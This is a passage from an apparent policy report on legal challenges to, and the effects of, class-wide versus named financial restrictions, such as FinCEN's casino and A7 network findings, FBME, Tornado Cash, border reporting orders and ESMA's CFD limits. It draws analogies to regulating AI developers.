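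The advantage of calling the list a class is mostly legal. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute, counts some casinos as financial institutions, but it identifies them by reference to US state and tribal law. The ten casinos hold Mexican licences, so if FinCEN had named them as foreign financial institutions, they could have objected that they were not financial institutions. A class of transactions only has to take place within, or involve, a foreign jurisdiction, and transactions at a casino in Mexico do.

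FinCEN could probably have overcome the objection. The Act lets Treasury treat a business as a financial institution if it does something similar to the businesses already listed, and FinCEN proposed such a definition in the same document. It chose the class finding as "the most efficient and effective means" of dealing with the casinos because they were so closely related.

The label also lets FinCEN make one case against ten businesses. In its published evidence, FinCEN described monthly payments linked to Midas Casino in Mazatlán and five others, but the only specific link for the remaining four was that the Mazatlán casino's leadership oversaw their operations. A finding against each casino as an institution would have drawn more attention to that difference. But FinCEN said it also relied on non-public information, which may be stronger.

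The rule would affect US banks in much the same way as the Huione rule. None of the casinos is known to have an account with a US institution. A US bank would have to close a foreign bank's correspondent account if the account processed a casino's transactions, warn foreign banks that serve the casinos, and screen payments for the ten names.

The screening would probably have missed the payments FinCEN was complaining about. FinCEN expected banks to catch any transfer that mentioned a casino "on its face". But the cartel affiliate had supplied more than 30 accounts in the names of other Mexican companies, and the casinos' managers were supposed to deposit cash in them. A search for "Midas Casino" would not find a deposit into another company's account. The rule could still deter banks from dealing with the casinos themselves, which may have been its purpose.

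At least one name on FinCEN's list appeared to be out of date. FinCEN believed that Casino Mirage had become Copa Kabana Casino, and its search suggested that Copa Kabana had permanently closed. The notice it drafted for US banks to send abroad still used the name Casino Mirage.

In *FinCEN's NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311*, the law firm Cooley treated the proposal as a widening of FinCEN's powers in practice. No final rule seems to have followed, and FinCEN still cited it as a proposal in June 2026. Treasury had other means of reaching the same people. On the day of the proposal, its sanctions office blocked members of the criminal group by name, according to *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates* from NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors.

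### The A7 network

On 5 October 2026, the day FinCEN announced the end of its mixing proposal, the Federal Register published the bureau's proposal for a different class of transactions, those involving the A7 Network. The Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor and a Russian state-owned bank created the network to evade sanctions, according to National Law Review's *Targeting Iran Finance, Treasury Sanctions Russia-Linked Sanctions Evasion A7 Network*.

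Suppose a sanctioned Russian firm owes money to a foreign supplier. The firm gives the network the supplier's details and the trade documents. The network settles the debt on its own books and assigns another company, which FinCEN calls a Sub-Agent, to appear as the payer. The banks in between see what looks like an ordinary company paying an invoice.

By June 2026 the A7 network had hundreds of Sub-Agents, with accounts at about 435 financial institutions in at least 83 countries. FinCEN found that they had processed more than $17 billion in eighteen months, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026).

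Treasury's sanctions office had already named several of the A7 Network's core companies in August 2025. Naming hundreds of Sub-Agents one by one would be slow, and the network could form new ones in the meantime. FinCEN instead proposed to cover transactions involving any company outside the United States "that is controlled by the A7 Network". Because the rule would apply to any such company controlled by a named organisation, it would cover new Sub-Agents without a new finding.

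FinCEN relied on section 9714(a) of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act instead of Section 311. Section 9714(a) lets it make a similar finding about Russian illicit finance and then prohibit transfers of funds directly, without going through correspondent accounts. FinCEN can use the Russia law against a named firm as well as a class. Justia's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, a list of the bureau's regulatory documents, includes a 2024 order under the same law against a single firm, PM2BTC.

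The legal basis requires a connection with Russian illicit finance, but Treasury announced the A7 proposal as part of a campaign against Iran. The proposed ban would apply to a Sub-Agent's payments whether the hidden customer was Russian, Iranian or North Korean. The class is broader than the purpose Congress named, but probably not broader than the danger, since the network serves all these customers through the same companies.

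This class is likely to include few innocent people compared with mixing, because ordinary companies do not lend their names to a sanctions-evasion network. But its members are much harder for a bank to identify, because a Sub-Agent exists to look like an ordinary trader. FinCEN published warning signs, including heavy payment volumes soon after a company forms, implausible prices, AI-altered documents and stray Cyrillic characters in English paperwork, but cautioned that no single sign is conclusive. A legitimate trading company that is new and growing fast could show several of them, and its bank might find it easier to close the account than to investigate.

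The rule's effect also depends on who identifies the Sub-Agents. National Law Review describes the class as covering any "identified" Sub-Agent. If FinCEN intends to publish the names, the rule will work like a blacklist that FinCEN can extend without making a new finding. If banks have to identify Sub-Agents themselves, they will face much the same problem as cryptocurrency exchanges did with mixing. FinCEN also described Sub-Agents as companies that the network "formed, acquired, or partnered with", and a partner may have plenty of other business and may not be under the network's control. Comments closed on 4 November 2026.

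### Big banks by threshold, other firms by name

Unlike Huione and A7, which hide from regulators, the largest financial firms publish audited accounts. Regulators worry about them because their failure could damage everyone else. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, covers the banks among them by criteria and the others by name.

Banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced stricter standards on matters such as capital and stress testing. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide which standards to apply to groups between $100 billion and $250 billion. With an automatic threshold, nobody has to prove that a particular bank is dangerous before the stricter standards apply. The drawback of a simple threshold became clear in March 2023, when Silicon Valley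 Bank collapsed with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve had applied lighter standards to banks of its size.

Insurers, finance companies and investment firms are harder than banks to compare by size alone. An insurer whose customers can't easily withdraw their money is less exposed to a run than a bank with the same assets. Congress therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of the financial regulators and chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can designate a non-bank firm if its distress or its activities "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the chair. The firm can contest the proposal at a hearing and then go to court. If the designation stands, the Federal Reserve supervises the firm.

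In practice, under guidance from 2012, the council began with a class of firms that had at least $50 billion in assets and also crossed one of several other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It then studied the candidates individually. It designated the insurer AIG and the finance company GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

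The council released GE Capital from its designation in June 2016, after the company had sold more than half its assets. MetLife sued instead, and in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled its designation. She found that the council's guidance committed it to assessing how vulnerable a firm was to distress, but that it had assumed MetLife's distress and denied departing from the guidance. The council had also not estimated the losses MetLife's failure would cause other firms, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

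A regulator applying a size threshold doesn't have to answer any of these questions. No official had to estimate how likely a bank with $300 billion in assets was to fail before the stricter standards applied to it. The judgment suggests that a regulator needs much more evidence to single out one firm than to apply a standard Congress has set for a whole category. There is a reasonable case for that, since a named firm bears a burden that its competitors don't. But the estimates Collyer wanted are hardest to make for a future crisis, which is what the council exists to prevent.

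The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in January 2018. The council had already released AIG, and it released Prudential that October, leaving no non-bank firm under designation.

In December 2019, the council adopted guidance that made regulating activities its first step. It would look for risky products and practices across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a firm only if that did not work, and only after weighing costs against benefits and assessing how likely the firm was to fall into distress. This answered the court's criticisms. There was also some reason to start with activities, because if ten insurers make the same dangerous investment, designating the largest does not stop the other nine.

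The weakness of this approach is that the council can't regulate an activity itself. It can recommend new standards to the responsible regulator, which may decline if it explains why. For most insurance business, the regulators are state officials. Some dangers also come from the whole firm, because activities that are safe separately can together make it fail. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said in 2023 that designating a firm under the 2019 guidance could take six years.

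The council replaced that guidance in November 2023. It no longer had to try the activities route first, weigh costs against benefits, or assess the likelihood of distress. It also published a separate framework for judging risks from both firms and activities. Congress had not changed the statute, so the council ended its preference for the activities route on its own initiative.

The council did not designate any firm under the 2023 guidance. In December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the council under the second Trump administration, wrote that it should pay more attention to economic growth and to the burden of existing rules. By then, the council had not designated a non-bank firm for eleven years.

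## What do courts require of class rules and named orders?

A judge overturned MetLife's designation because she found the council's reasoning inadequate. The company had a statutory right to a hearing and to sue, which most targets of financial restrictions lack. A foreign bank that FinCEN names can comment on the proposed rule, while a cheque casher who falls within a class may learn of the restriction only when it is published. Both can sue, but they tend to win on different grounds.

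### What an agency owes a named bank

FBME Bank was licensed in Tanzania but did most of its business in Cyprus. In July 2014, FinCEN found it to be of primary money laundering concern. According to the finding, FBME's customers included the head of an international drug-trafficking network and a front company for a sanctioned Syrian weapons research centre. FinCEN also counted at least 4,500 suspicious wire transfers, worth at least $875 million, between late 2006 and early 2013. A year after the finding, FinCEN issued a final rule barring US institutions from holding correspondent accounts for FBME, and the bank sued.

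Measure five of Section 311 requires a regulation, so a restriction on one bank goes through a process designed for rules about whole industries. The bank can see the proposal and comment on it, but Section 311 also lets FinCEN rely on classified evidence that the bank can't see.

In *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (2015), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect. He accepted that FinCEN could keep classified evidence secret and summarise the confidential reports that other banks had filed about FBME's transactions. But FinCEN had also relied on ordinary documents that it never showed the bank, including an article about Cyprus's reputation for "shady cash" and a blog post linking FBME to payments for fake antivirus software. The government's lawyer suggested that disclosing only the unclassified material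 would give a misleading picture. Cooper thought this was backwards, because a target that can't see the secret evidence has a greater need to see the rest.

He also faulted FinCEN for not explaining why it had banned the accounts outright instead of imposing conditions on them, which the same subsection of the statute also allows. But after reading the classified evidence, he was "not inclined to second guess" FinCEN's finding about the bank.

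FinCEN reopened the comment period and issued a second rule in March 2016. That September, Cooper wrote in *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (2016) that he knew of no earlier court challenge to a Section 311 rule. He held that FinCEN had to release all the unclassified material it relied on. If it publicly justified the rule with an important fact, it also had to reveal that fact in time for people to dispute it, even if the fact came from a classified source. FinCEN had again disclosed too little, but Cooper considered these errors harmless. He sent the rule back because FinCEN had not properly answered FBME's criticisms of its figures.

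One criticism was that FinCEN had looked at the total amount of suspicious activity instead of its share of FBME's business. FinCEN replied that a proportional test would let a large bank handle large sums of criminal money as long as it had enough honest customers. FBME also wanted a benchmark for how many suspicious transactions were too many, and FinCEN answered that this would give launderers a target to stay under. In *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Mnuchin* (2017), Judge Cooper upheld the rule. An agency must give reasoned answers to significant comments, but the answers do not have to satisfy the commenters.

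FinCEN's answer about totals is more convincing for a bank than it would be for a class of transactions. The agency can't change how much money passed through FBME, but it can increase the total for a class by defining the class more broadly. This may be why FinCEN emphasized the share of criminal money in its case against mixing.

FBME also claimed a constitutional right to due process. Cooper thought that a foreign bank with few connections to the United States probably had no such right, and that FBME had received enough process anyway. A US company would have a stronger claim, so an American AI developer could probably demand more process from an agency that named it than a Chinese developer could.

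The litigation delayed the rule until April 2017, when an appeals court refused to suspend it while FBME appealed, according to FinCEN's *Update Regarding Imposition of Fifth Special Measure against FBME Bank, Ltd*. But the bank gained little from the delay, because US banks had started closing its accounts after FinCEN published the finding in 2014.

A named bank can also lose its chance to sue. FinCEN named Banca Privada d'Andorra in 2015, and the Andorran authorities took over the bank and sold its assets. Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Challenge to FinCEN Section 311 Finding* explains that the challenge failed partly because the sale was final, so a ruling against FinCEN could no longer influence what Andorra did. The firm advised other targets to prevent any irreversible sale, though they may not have the power to do so.

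### Whether the statute covers the target

An agency with good evidence can still lose in court if Congress has not given it power over what it names. Treasury lost this way over Tornado Cash, a mixer that North Korean hackers had used. Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted it in August 2022. Sanctions go further than Section 311 because they freeze the target's property and forbid Americans to deal in it. OFAC listed a website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain when a user sends them a transaction.

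Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The users argued that the government had blacklisted software that belonged to nobody. Tornado Cash mixes coins in pools that run on smart contracts. The developers could originally change these contracts, but they gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools or keep anyone from using them.

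OFAC had acted mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A federal judge in Texas ruled for Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023). The Fifth Circuit reversed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), reasoning that property must be something a person can own and keep others out of, and that nobody could do that with the pools. The judges added that the blacklisting had not stopped the North Koreans from retrieving their coins, because the software kept running.

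The Fifth Circuit's ruling protects only contracts that nobody can change, and leaves OFAC free to sanction the hackers, whom the agency had already named. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation counted as a foreign "person", and it acknowledged that developers could disconnect contracts they still controlled. It invited Congress to update the 1977 law.

Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. In the explanation quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues" and did not concede that the sanctions had been unlawful. It then told the trial court that the case was moot. The users objected that removing the sanctions was not enough, and in April a judge permanently barred Treasury from enforcing them, as Keely (2025) reported in *Feds Barred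 From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*.

A class rule could have avoided the question of who owned the pools. FinCEN's mixing proposal put a reporting duty on US exchanges, so it would have covered coins from Tornado Cash whether or not anyone owned the software. AI models with published weights resemble the pools in that the developer can't recall the copies. But a developer usually claims rights in the weights and can stop distributing them, so a court might well treat the weights as property.

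### Whether a class needs public comment

In 1988, Congress let Treasury demand extra reports from businesses in a chosen area by order instead of by regulation. Treasury explained in 1989 that it would identify the affected businesses individually and send each one the order by certified or registered mail. It would usually do so in confidence, because criminals who learned which branches were reporting would go elsewhere.

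In March 2025, FinCEN used it for a class, ordering every money services business (such as a cheque casher or currency exchange) in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. The usual threshold is $10,000. More than a million people live in those ZIP codes. FinCEN published the order.

Esperanza Gomez Escobar runs a small shop in San Diego where people cash pay cheques and send money abroad. The shop had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, but the order covered about 99 percent of its business. She estimated filling out the forms would take 14 to 17 hours a day. In the week the order was in force, she lost more than half the customers she explained it to. Some feared the government would put them on a list of criminals. A similar business five minutes' drive away was outside the listed ZIP codes and did not have to file the forms.

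In *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (July 2026), two of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld an injunction against the order in southern California. They concluded that the order was probably a rule, despite its label, because it applied to businesses FinCEN had not named, relied on general facts rather than a dispute about particular ones, and settled a question of policy. FinCEN therefore should have asked for public comment first. The dissenting judge wanted the trial court to look more closely at whether the shop would suffer irreparable harm.

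FinCEN's reasons were also poorly documented and incomplete. The main document it produced was an internal memo dated "March XX", with edits still marked and no date for the director's approval. The government's lawyer could not tell the trial judge whether anyone had ever issued it. The Ninth Circuit found that FinCEN had entirely failed to consider what compliance would cost the businesses. FBME, by contrast, eventually lost because FinCEN supplemented its reasons after the court pointed out the gaps.

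The Texas cases dealt more directly with the choice of ZIP codes. In *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*, a federal judge in San Antonio blocked the order for the businesses that had sued. One section of the opinion is headed "The Zip Codes are Arbitrary", and another concerns FinCEN's failure to consider how the cartels would respond. A judge in El Paso adopted the same reasoning in October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reported that when the San Antonio case reached the Fifth Circuit, Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod suggested the selection was "random".

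Any geographic boundary excludes some nearby businesses, so that alone can't be enough to invalidate it. But many of these ZIP codes were surrounded by others that FinCEN had left out, so a launderer could avoid the order with a short drive, while a shopkeeper could not move so easily. By publishing the list, FinCEN also gave up the secrecy that Treasury had once thought necessary.

FinCEN replaced the first order in September 2025 with one that had a $1,000 threshold and wider coverage, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN's reporting order for businesses* (2026). It renewed the order again in September 2026, but only for parts of Texas and New Mexico. The Fifth Circuit had still not ruled, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents Gomez Escobar.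 If the Fifth Circuit sides with FinCEN, the appeals courts will be split. Meanwhile, two neighbouring shops in Texas can have different duties because only one of them sued. No appeals court has decided whether the reports amount to an unreasonable search. The California judges expressly left that claim open, as the privacy blog Papers, Please! pointed out in *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026).

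### Whether the whole class is suspicious

FinCEN asked for public comment on its rule about home sales. The rule requires title companies and other professionals who handle a sale to report it when the buyer is a company or trust and no regulated lender finances the purchase. Banks check their borrowers for signs of money laundering, so a criminal who buys a house outright through a company avoids those checks. FinCEN finalised the rule in August 2024 and later postponed its start to March 2026.

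Title companies sued in Florida and Texas. They mainly argued that the Bank Secrecy Act allows Treasury to demand reports of "suspicious" transactions, and that buying a house without a mortgage is not inherently suspicious. Families use trusts to plan inheritances, and small landlords hold houses through companies. FinCEN argued that Congress had given it broad power to require reports, and that this kind of sale was risky enough to justify requiring them.

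In December 2025, a magistrate judge in Florida recommended upholding the rule, but in March 2026 a federal judge in eastern Texas set it aside because FinCEN had not shown that it could treat the entire category as suspicious. The dispute is about over-inclusion, and how much is allowed depends on the wording of the statute. The category can include many innocent buyers if Congress has authorised reports on a category, but if Congress has authorised reports only on suspicious transactions, the agency needs evidence that membership of the class is itself a reason for suspicion.

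A legislature could avoid the dispute by putting the criterion in the statute, as California legislators did when they chose the 10^26 threshold in the state's AI law. A developer who thinks the threshold is wrong can't argue that an agency exceeded its powers. The developer would need a constitutional argument, and courts generally uphold economic legislation that has any rational basis.

### Laws that name a company

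Congress can also name its target in a statute, but the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that single out people for punishment without a trial. A court asks whether the law specifies its target and whether the burden it imposes counts as punishment. A law can be a bill of attainder without naming anyone. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to serve as union officers, because Congress had in effect found a group of people guilty of being dangerous. The Court distinguished a banking law that barred people who worked for securities underwriters from also working for certain banks, because that law described a conflict of interest that could tempt anybody.

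Naming one company does not automatically make a law a bill of attainder either. The Russian company Kaspersky Lab makes antivirus software, which needs deep access to the computers it protects. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and that December Congress banned the government from using them. Kaspersky sued over both measures, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018).

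The judges considered whether the ban resembled historical punishments, whether it reasonably served some purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had meant to punish. They accepted that Congress was protecting government networks from Russian intrusion. Kaspersky lost one large customer but could still sell to everyone else in the country. Congress did not have to choose the least burdensome solution, but a burden far out of proportion to the stated purpose would have suggested that the purpose was a pretence.

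The statute also left Kaspersky without standing to challenge the department's order. Even if the order was unlawful, cancelling it would not have let agencies buy the software again. A firm that might have won against an agency on grounds of notice and evidence, as FBME did at first, can lose that chance when Congress enacts the same restriction.

Companies can also make a "class of one" claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village wanted a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. She had to show that the village had intentionally treated her differently from people in the same position without a rational basis, but she did not need to belong to a disfavoured group.

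That is hard to show. In 2008, the Court refused to apply the theory to government employees and observed that some decisions are discretionary by nature. A police officer who stops one speeding driver on a busy road does not violate that driver's right to equal treatment. An agency that names one AI developer could argue that it has similar discretion, or that no other developer is in the same position. The second argument gets easier to make as the number of comparable firms falls, so a company at the front of the field may find it hardest to prove that it was singled out.

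### When the target is a speaker

TikTok made both kinds of claim against a law Congress passed in April 2024, and also argued that the government had restricted speech. The law forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute or support TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. It names ByteDance and TikTok, but also lets the president add other apps that meet certain criteria, including control by a foreign adversary and more than a million monthly users. For those apps, the president must give public notice and report to Congress. TikTok complained that Congress had denied it the process that any later target would receive.

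The appeals court in Washington rejected the attainder and equal protection claims against the TikTok ban in December 2024. It held that the ban was not a punishment because ByteDance could end it by selling TikTok. The Supreme Court took up only the free-speech question and ruled for the government in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They then asked whether the law depended on what TikTok's users said, which would have triggered strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. They found that Congress's aim of keeping China from collecting data on some 170 million Americans was an adequate reason unrelated to content, so the government had to meet only an intermediate standard.

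Naming mattered here because a law that burdens one speaker and spares others may be motivated by dislike of what that speaker says. The Court accepted that TikTok's size, its vulnerability to Chinese control and the data it collected justified different treatment. Other apps also collect a lot of data, but the government could address one part of the problem first. The justices warned that a law aimed at a different speaker would need its own analysis, so the case is a weak precedent for naming an American company that no foreign government controls.

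Courts have not settled how much of AI development counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms and the text that people use models to write, but probably not model weights. The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a cryptographer who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. He won in the lower court and before an appeals panel, which treated the source code that programmers read as expression. But the panel's decision never became binding, so a court could treat model weights, which no human reads, differently.

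The type of restriction also matters. A rule that developers must get approval before releasing a model would resemble a licensing scheme for films, which courts allow if the decision is prompt and a judge can review it. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive a court challenge. They are much less confident about a law that classified AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Their doubts about the second policy carry some weight because they think both policies are sound, but courts have not yet tested either prediction.

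A compute threshold is fairly safe from this kind of attack because the number of operations in a training run has nothing to do with what the model says or who built it. Legislators would lose that advantage if they defined a class by outputs, such as models that produce "misleading" political answers. An order against a named developer raises a different suspicion, that officials disliked the company's public statements or the way its models respond.

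Officials can also retaliate against a speaker by pressuring the companies it relies on. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun-rights group pursue a claim that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. The regulator had authority over those companies, but if the allegations were true, she had used it to punish speech she could not have banned herself. An agency that pressured cloud providers to drop an AI developer because of its views could face the same claim, even if it never issued a formal order.

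A rule with general criteria can still be suspected of singling out particular actors. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publication used in a year. Only 11 publishers owed anything in the first year, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983, partly because it fell on so few papers. A spending threshold that covers five to ten AI developers is not a tax on the press, and there is an obvious safety reason to focus on the largest developers. But a court that regarded those developers as speakers could ask why the threshold was set at that level.

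### Who can sue in the European Union

The difference between a general act and an individual decision matters more in EU law, because it affects whether a company can bring a challenge at all. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can directly challenge an act addressed to it, but to challenge legislation addressed to everyone, it must show that the act is of "direct and individual concern" to it.

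The Court of Justice set a strict test for individual concern in 1963. Plaumann, a German company that imported clementines, wanted to challenge a decision addressed to the German government about import duty. The court rejected the case because anyone could go into the clementine trade. The decision had to affect Plaumann through some characteristic that set it apart from everybody else, almost as if the decision had been addressed to it. Since 2009, companies have had an easier way to challenge general acts that are not legislation, as long as the act affects them directly and needs no implementing measures.

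Under the AI Act, a developer that the Commission designates by name receives a decision addressed to it and can challenge that decision in the EU's General Court. A developer that meets the compute threshold would have trouble challenging the threshold itself, because it is set in legislation and applies to anyone who trains a large enough model. This would probably be true even if only a handful of companies met the threshold, since others could meet it later. The developer could still argue that the threshold was unlawful when contesting a later decision that applied the Act to it, but it might have to wait until the Commission acted against it.

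## Do class restrictions in finance change behaviour?

Economists have tested only a handful of financial restrictions. Judges reviewing a financial rule usually ask whether the agency had the power to make it and explained its reasons, not whether it works. One of the best-studied class rules covers companies that buy homes without a mortgage, and two teams using the same property records reached opposite conclusions about it.

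### Companies that buy homes with cash

Until 2016, nobody had to check who was behind a company that paid for a house outright. In January of that year, FinCEN announced an order for Miami-Dade County and Manhattan, under the same power it later used near the Mexican border. From 1 March, title insurers, which protect buyers against flaws in the seller's ownership, had to report who was behind any company that bought a home without a loan for more than $1 million in Miami-Dade or $3 million in Manhattan. Only the authorities saw the reports. FinCEN added 12 counties that August, and by the end of 2018 the requirement covered 22 counties with a single threshold of $300,000.

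If many of these buyers were hiding from the authorities, purchases should have fallen after the order took effect. In *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, Hundtofte and Rantala (2018) fitted one trend to weekly purchases before the order took effect and another to purchases afterwards, and treated the gap between the two at that date as the order's effect. In a summary for ProMarket (2018), they estimated that the dollar value of company cash purchases fell by 66 percent, or $45 billion a year, across 17 states and Washington, DC. Prices of expensive homes in the targeted counties also rose 4 to 5 percent less than expected.

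Purchases also fell in counties the order did not cover. Hundtofte and Rantala suspected that buyers everywhere feared the next expansion. That is possible, since FinCEN did expand the orders, but a nationwide drop could also come from a change in record-keeping. FinCEN had said that about 30 percent of the covered purchases involved someone a bank had previously reported as suspicious. In *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, a set of comments on the paper, Ozdagli questioned why so many of the other buyers would leave too.

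*The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) attributes most of the drop in company purchases to missing data. Both this study and Hundtofte and Rantala's used records compiled by the property company Zillow, in which a two-letter code classifies each buyer as an individual, a company, a trust and so on. Hundtofte and Rantala identified companies by that code and discarded sales where it was missing. But the code was missing for 46 percent of corporate buyers and less than 1 percent of individuals, and the gaps became much more common during 2016, so company purchases seemed to disappear just as the orders began.

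Collin's team identified companies from their names instead, by searching for words such as "LLC" and "Corp". They found about 4.5 million corporate purchases between 2015 and 2019, compared with 2.6 million using the codes, and the large drop disappeared. They also considered whether buyers had left the code blank to avoid detection, which is unlikely because the code appears to have been added when the database was compiled. It was also missing even more often for sellers, whom the orders did not ask about. Hundtofte and Rantala had written that searching for "LLC" gave similar results, but Collin's team took this to be a check only on the codes that were present.

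Collin and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing 18 counties that came under an order with similar counties that had not yet come under one. In the following year, the covered counties had roughly 4 percent fewer company cash purchases than expected. The margin of error ran from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 12 percent, which rules out a two-thirds fall but not a modest one.

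A county-wide count could also miss an effect on expensive homes. In Miami, only about 7 percent of company cash purchases were above the first threshold, so the county total would barely have changed even if all of them had stopped. The team therefore repeated the calculation for the price ranges each order covered, and found a small rise that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

There is stronger evidence that the first order changed behaviour. In one version of the price-range calculation, covered purchases in Miami and Manhattan fell by about a third, and purchases by newly formed companies also dropped. But this estimate comes from two unusual property markets, and it shrank when the team grouped prices differently. In a separate test that built a comparison from other counties, ordinary mortgage purchases of expensive homes also fell, and Collin's team concluded that local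 shocks probably explained the decline.

### Why buyers may have ignored the orders

People adjust home purchases to avoid taxes. New York charges a 1 percent tax on homes that sell for $1 million or more, and sales cluster just below that price. Collin and colleagues found this cluster in Zillow's records but none below any of FinCEN's five reporting thresholds. Buyers also did not switch to trusts, which FinCEN's orders exempted. The only hint of displacement was that companies spent more on homes bought with mortgages from banks with a record of regulatory trouble, though the number of such purchases did not clearly rise.

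Perhaps few launderers were buying these homes before the orders. But the orders also had weaknesses that would have let launderers carry on. The first order covered payment by currency and certain bank-issued cheques, but not by personal cheque or wire transfer. By August 2019, title insurers had filed 23,659 reports, while property records showed at least 26,415 purchases that required one, a count that excluded three Texas counties. FinCEN had checked only one of 29 insurers for compliance. As of 2020, officials knew of no property that the government had seized because of a report.

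Collin's team favours weak enforcement as the explanation, partly because 37 percent of the reports involved someone who had already appeared in a bank's suspicious activity report. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because banks tend to report large transfers by companies whether or not a crime is involved. The Texas judge who set aside FinCEN's nationwide rule on home sales was not persuaded by a later version of the figure, 42 percent. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates FinCEN Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*, the court objected that the figure came from markets FinCEN had selected in advance.

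The orders may still have been useful even if they deterred no one. FinCEN also wanted information, and six enforcement agencies used the reports in investigations, a benefit that a study of purchases cannot measure.

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK required offshore companies that owned property to name their real owners in a public register. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad*, found that new purchases by companies registered in tax havens then fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies. Journalists and creditors could read this register, while only officials could read the American reports, which may explain the difference between the two countries. But Britain was also imposing sanctions on wealthy Russians at the time, and some of them would have used companies in tax havens.

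The nationwide US rule would have been a better test because it covered sales at any price, an estimated 800,000 or more a year. It was in force for only a few weeks before the Texas ruling. The government has appealed, as Mondaq's *What Is Going On With FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?* explains, but title companies do not have to file in the meantime.

### European limits on risky trading

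In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, banned firms from selling binary options to retail clients and limited how much those clients could borrow to trade contracts for difference (CFDs). A binary option pays a fixed sum if, say, the euro is above a certain price at noon, and nothing otherwise. A CFD pays the change in an asset's price, and the customer puts down only a fraction of the asset's value. Some brokers had offered leverage of 200 to 1, at which a half-percent price move against the customer wipes out the deposit.

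ESMA justified the limits with national regulators' studies, which found that 74 to 89 percent of retail CFD accounts lost money. Average losses ranged from €1,600 to €29,000 per client. The binary options ban began on 2 July 2018 and the CFD limits on 1 August. The limits capped leverage at 30 to 1 for major currencies and 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. ESMA could act for only three months at a time, so it renewed the measures until national regulators had replaced them with their own in 2019.

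When ESMA renewed the CFD limits, it reported that the number of retail accounts, their trading volume and the money in them had all fallen. Revenue at the British broker IG Group fell 16 percent in the year to May 2019, and revenue at its rival Plus500 fell 68 percent between the first half of 2018 and the first half of 2019. The limits did not cause the whole decline in revenue, because a cryptocurrency boom had made early 2018 unusually profitable.

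Some of the trading moved instead of stopping. The leverage limits protected only "retail" clients, and a client could ask for professional status by meeting two of three tests: frequent large trades, a portfolio above €500,000, or a year's work in finance. In July 2019, ESMA warned that brokers were promoting professional status and offering to move clients to affiliates outside the EU, where the limits did not apply and brokers could keep the customer at the old leverage. ESMA did not publish how much of the lost volume moved to professional accounts or foreign affiliates, so the fall in EU retail trading overstates the fall in risky trading by an unknown amount.

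It is also unclear how much the limits helped those who stayed. In 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority still said that about 80 percent of CFD customers lost money. The limits may have helped anyway, because lower leverage mainly reduces how much people lose and how quickly. Losses can shrink even if the share of accounts that lose money stays the same.

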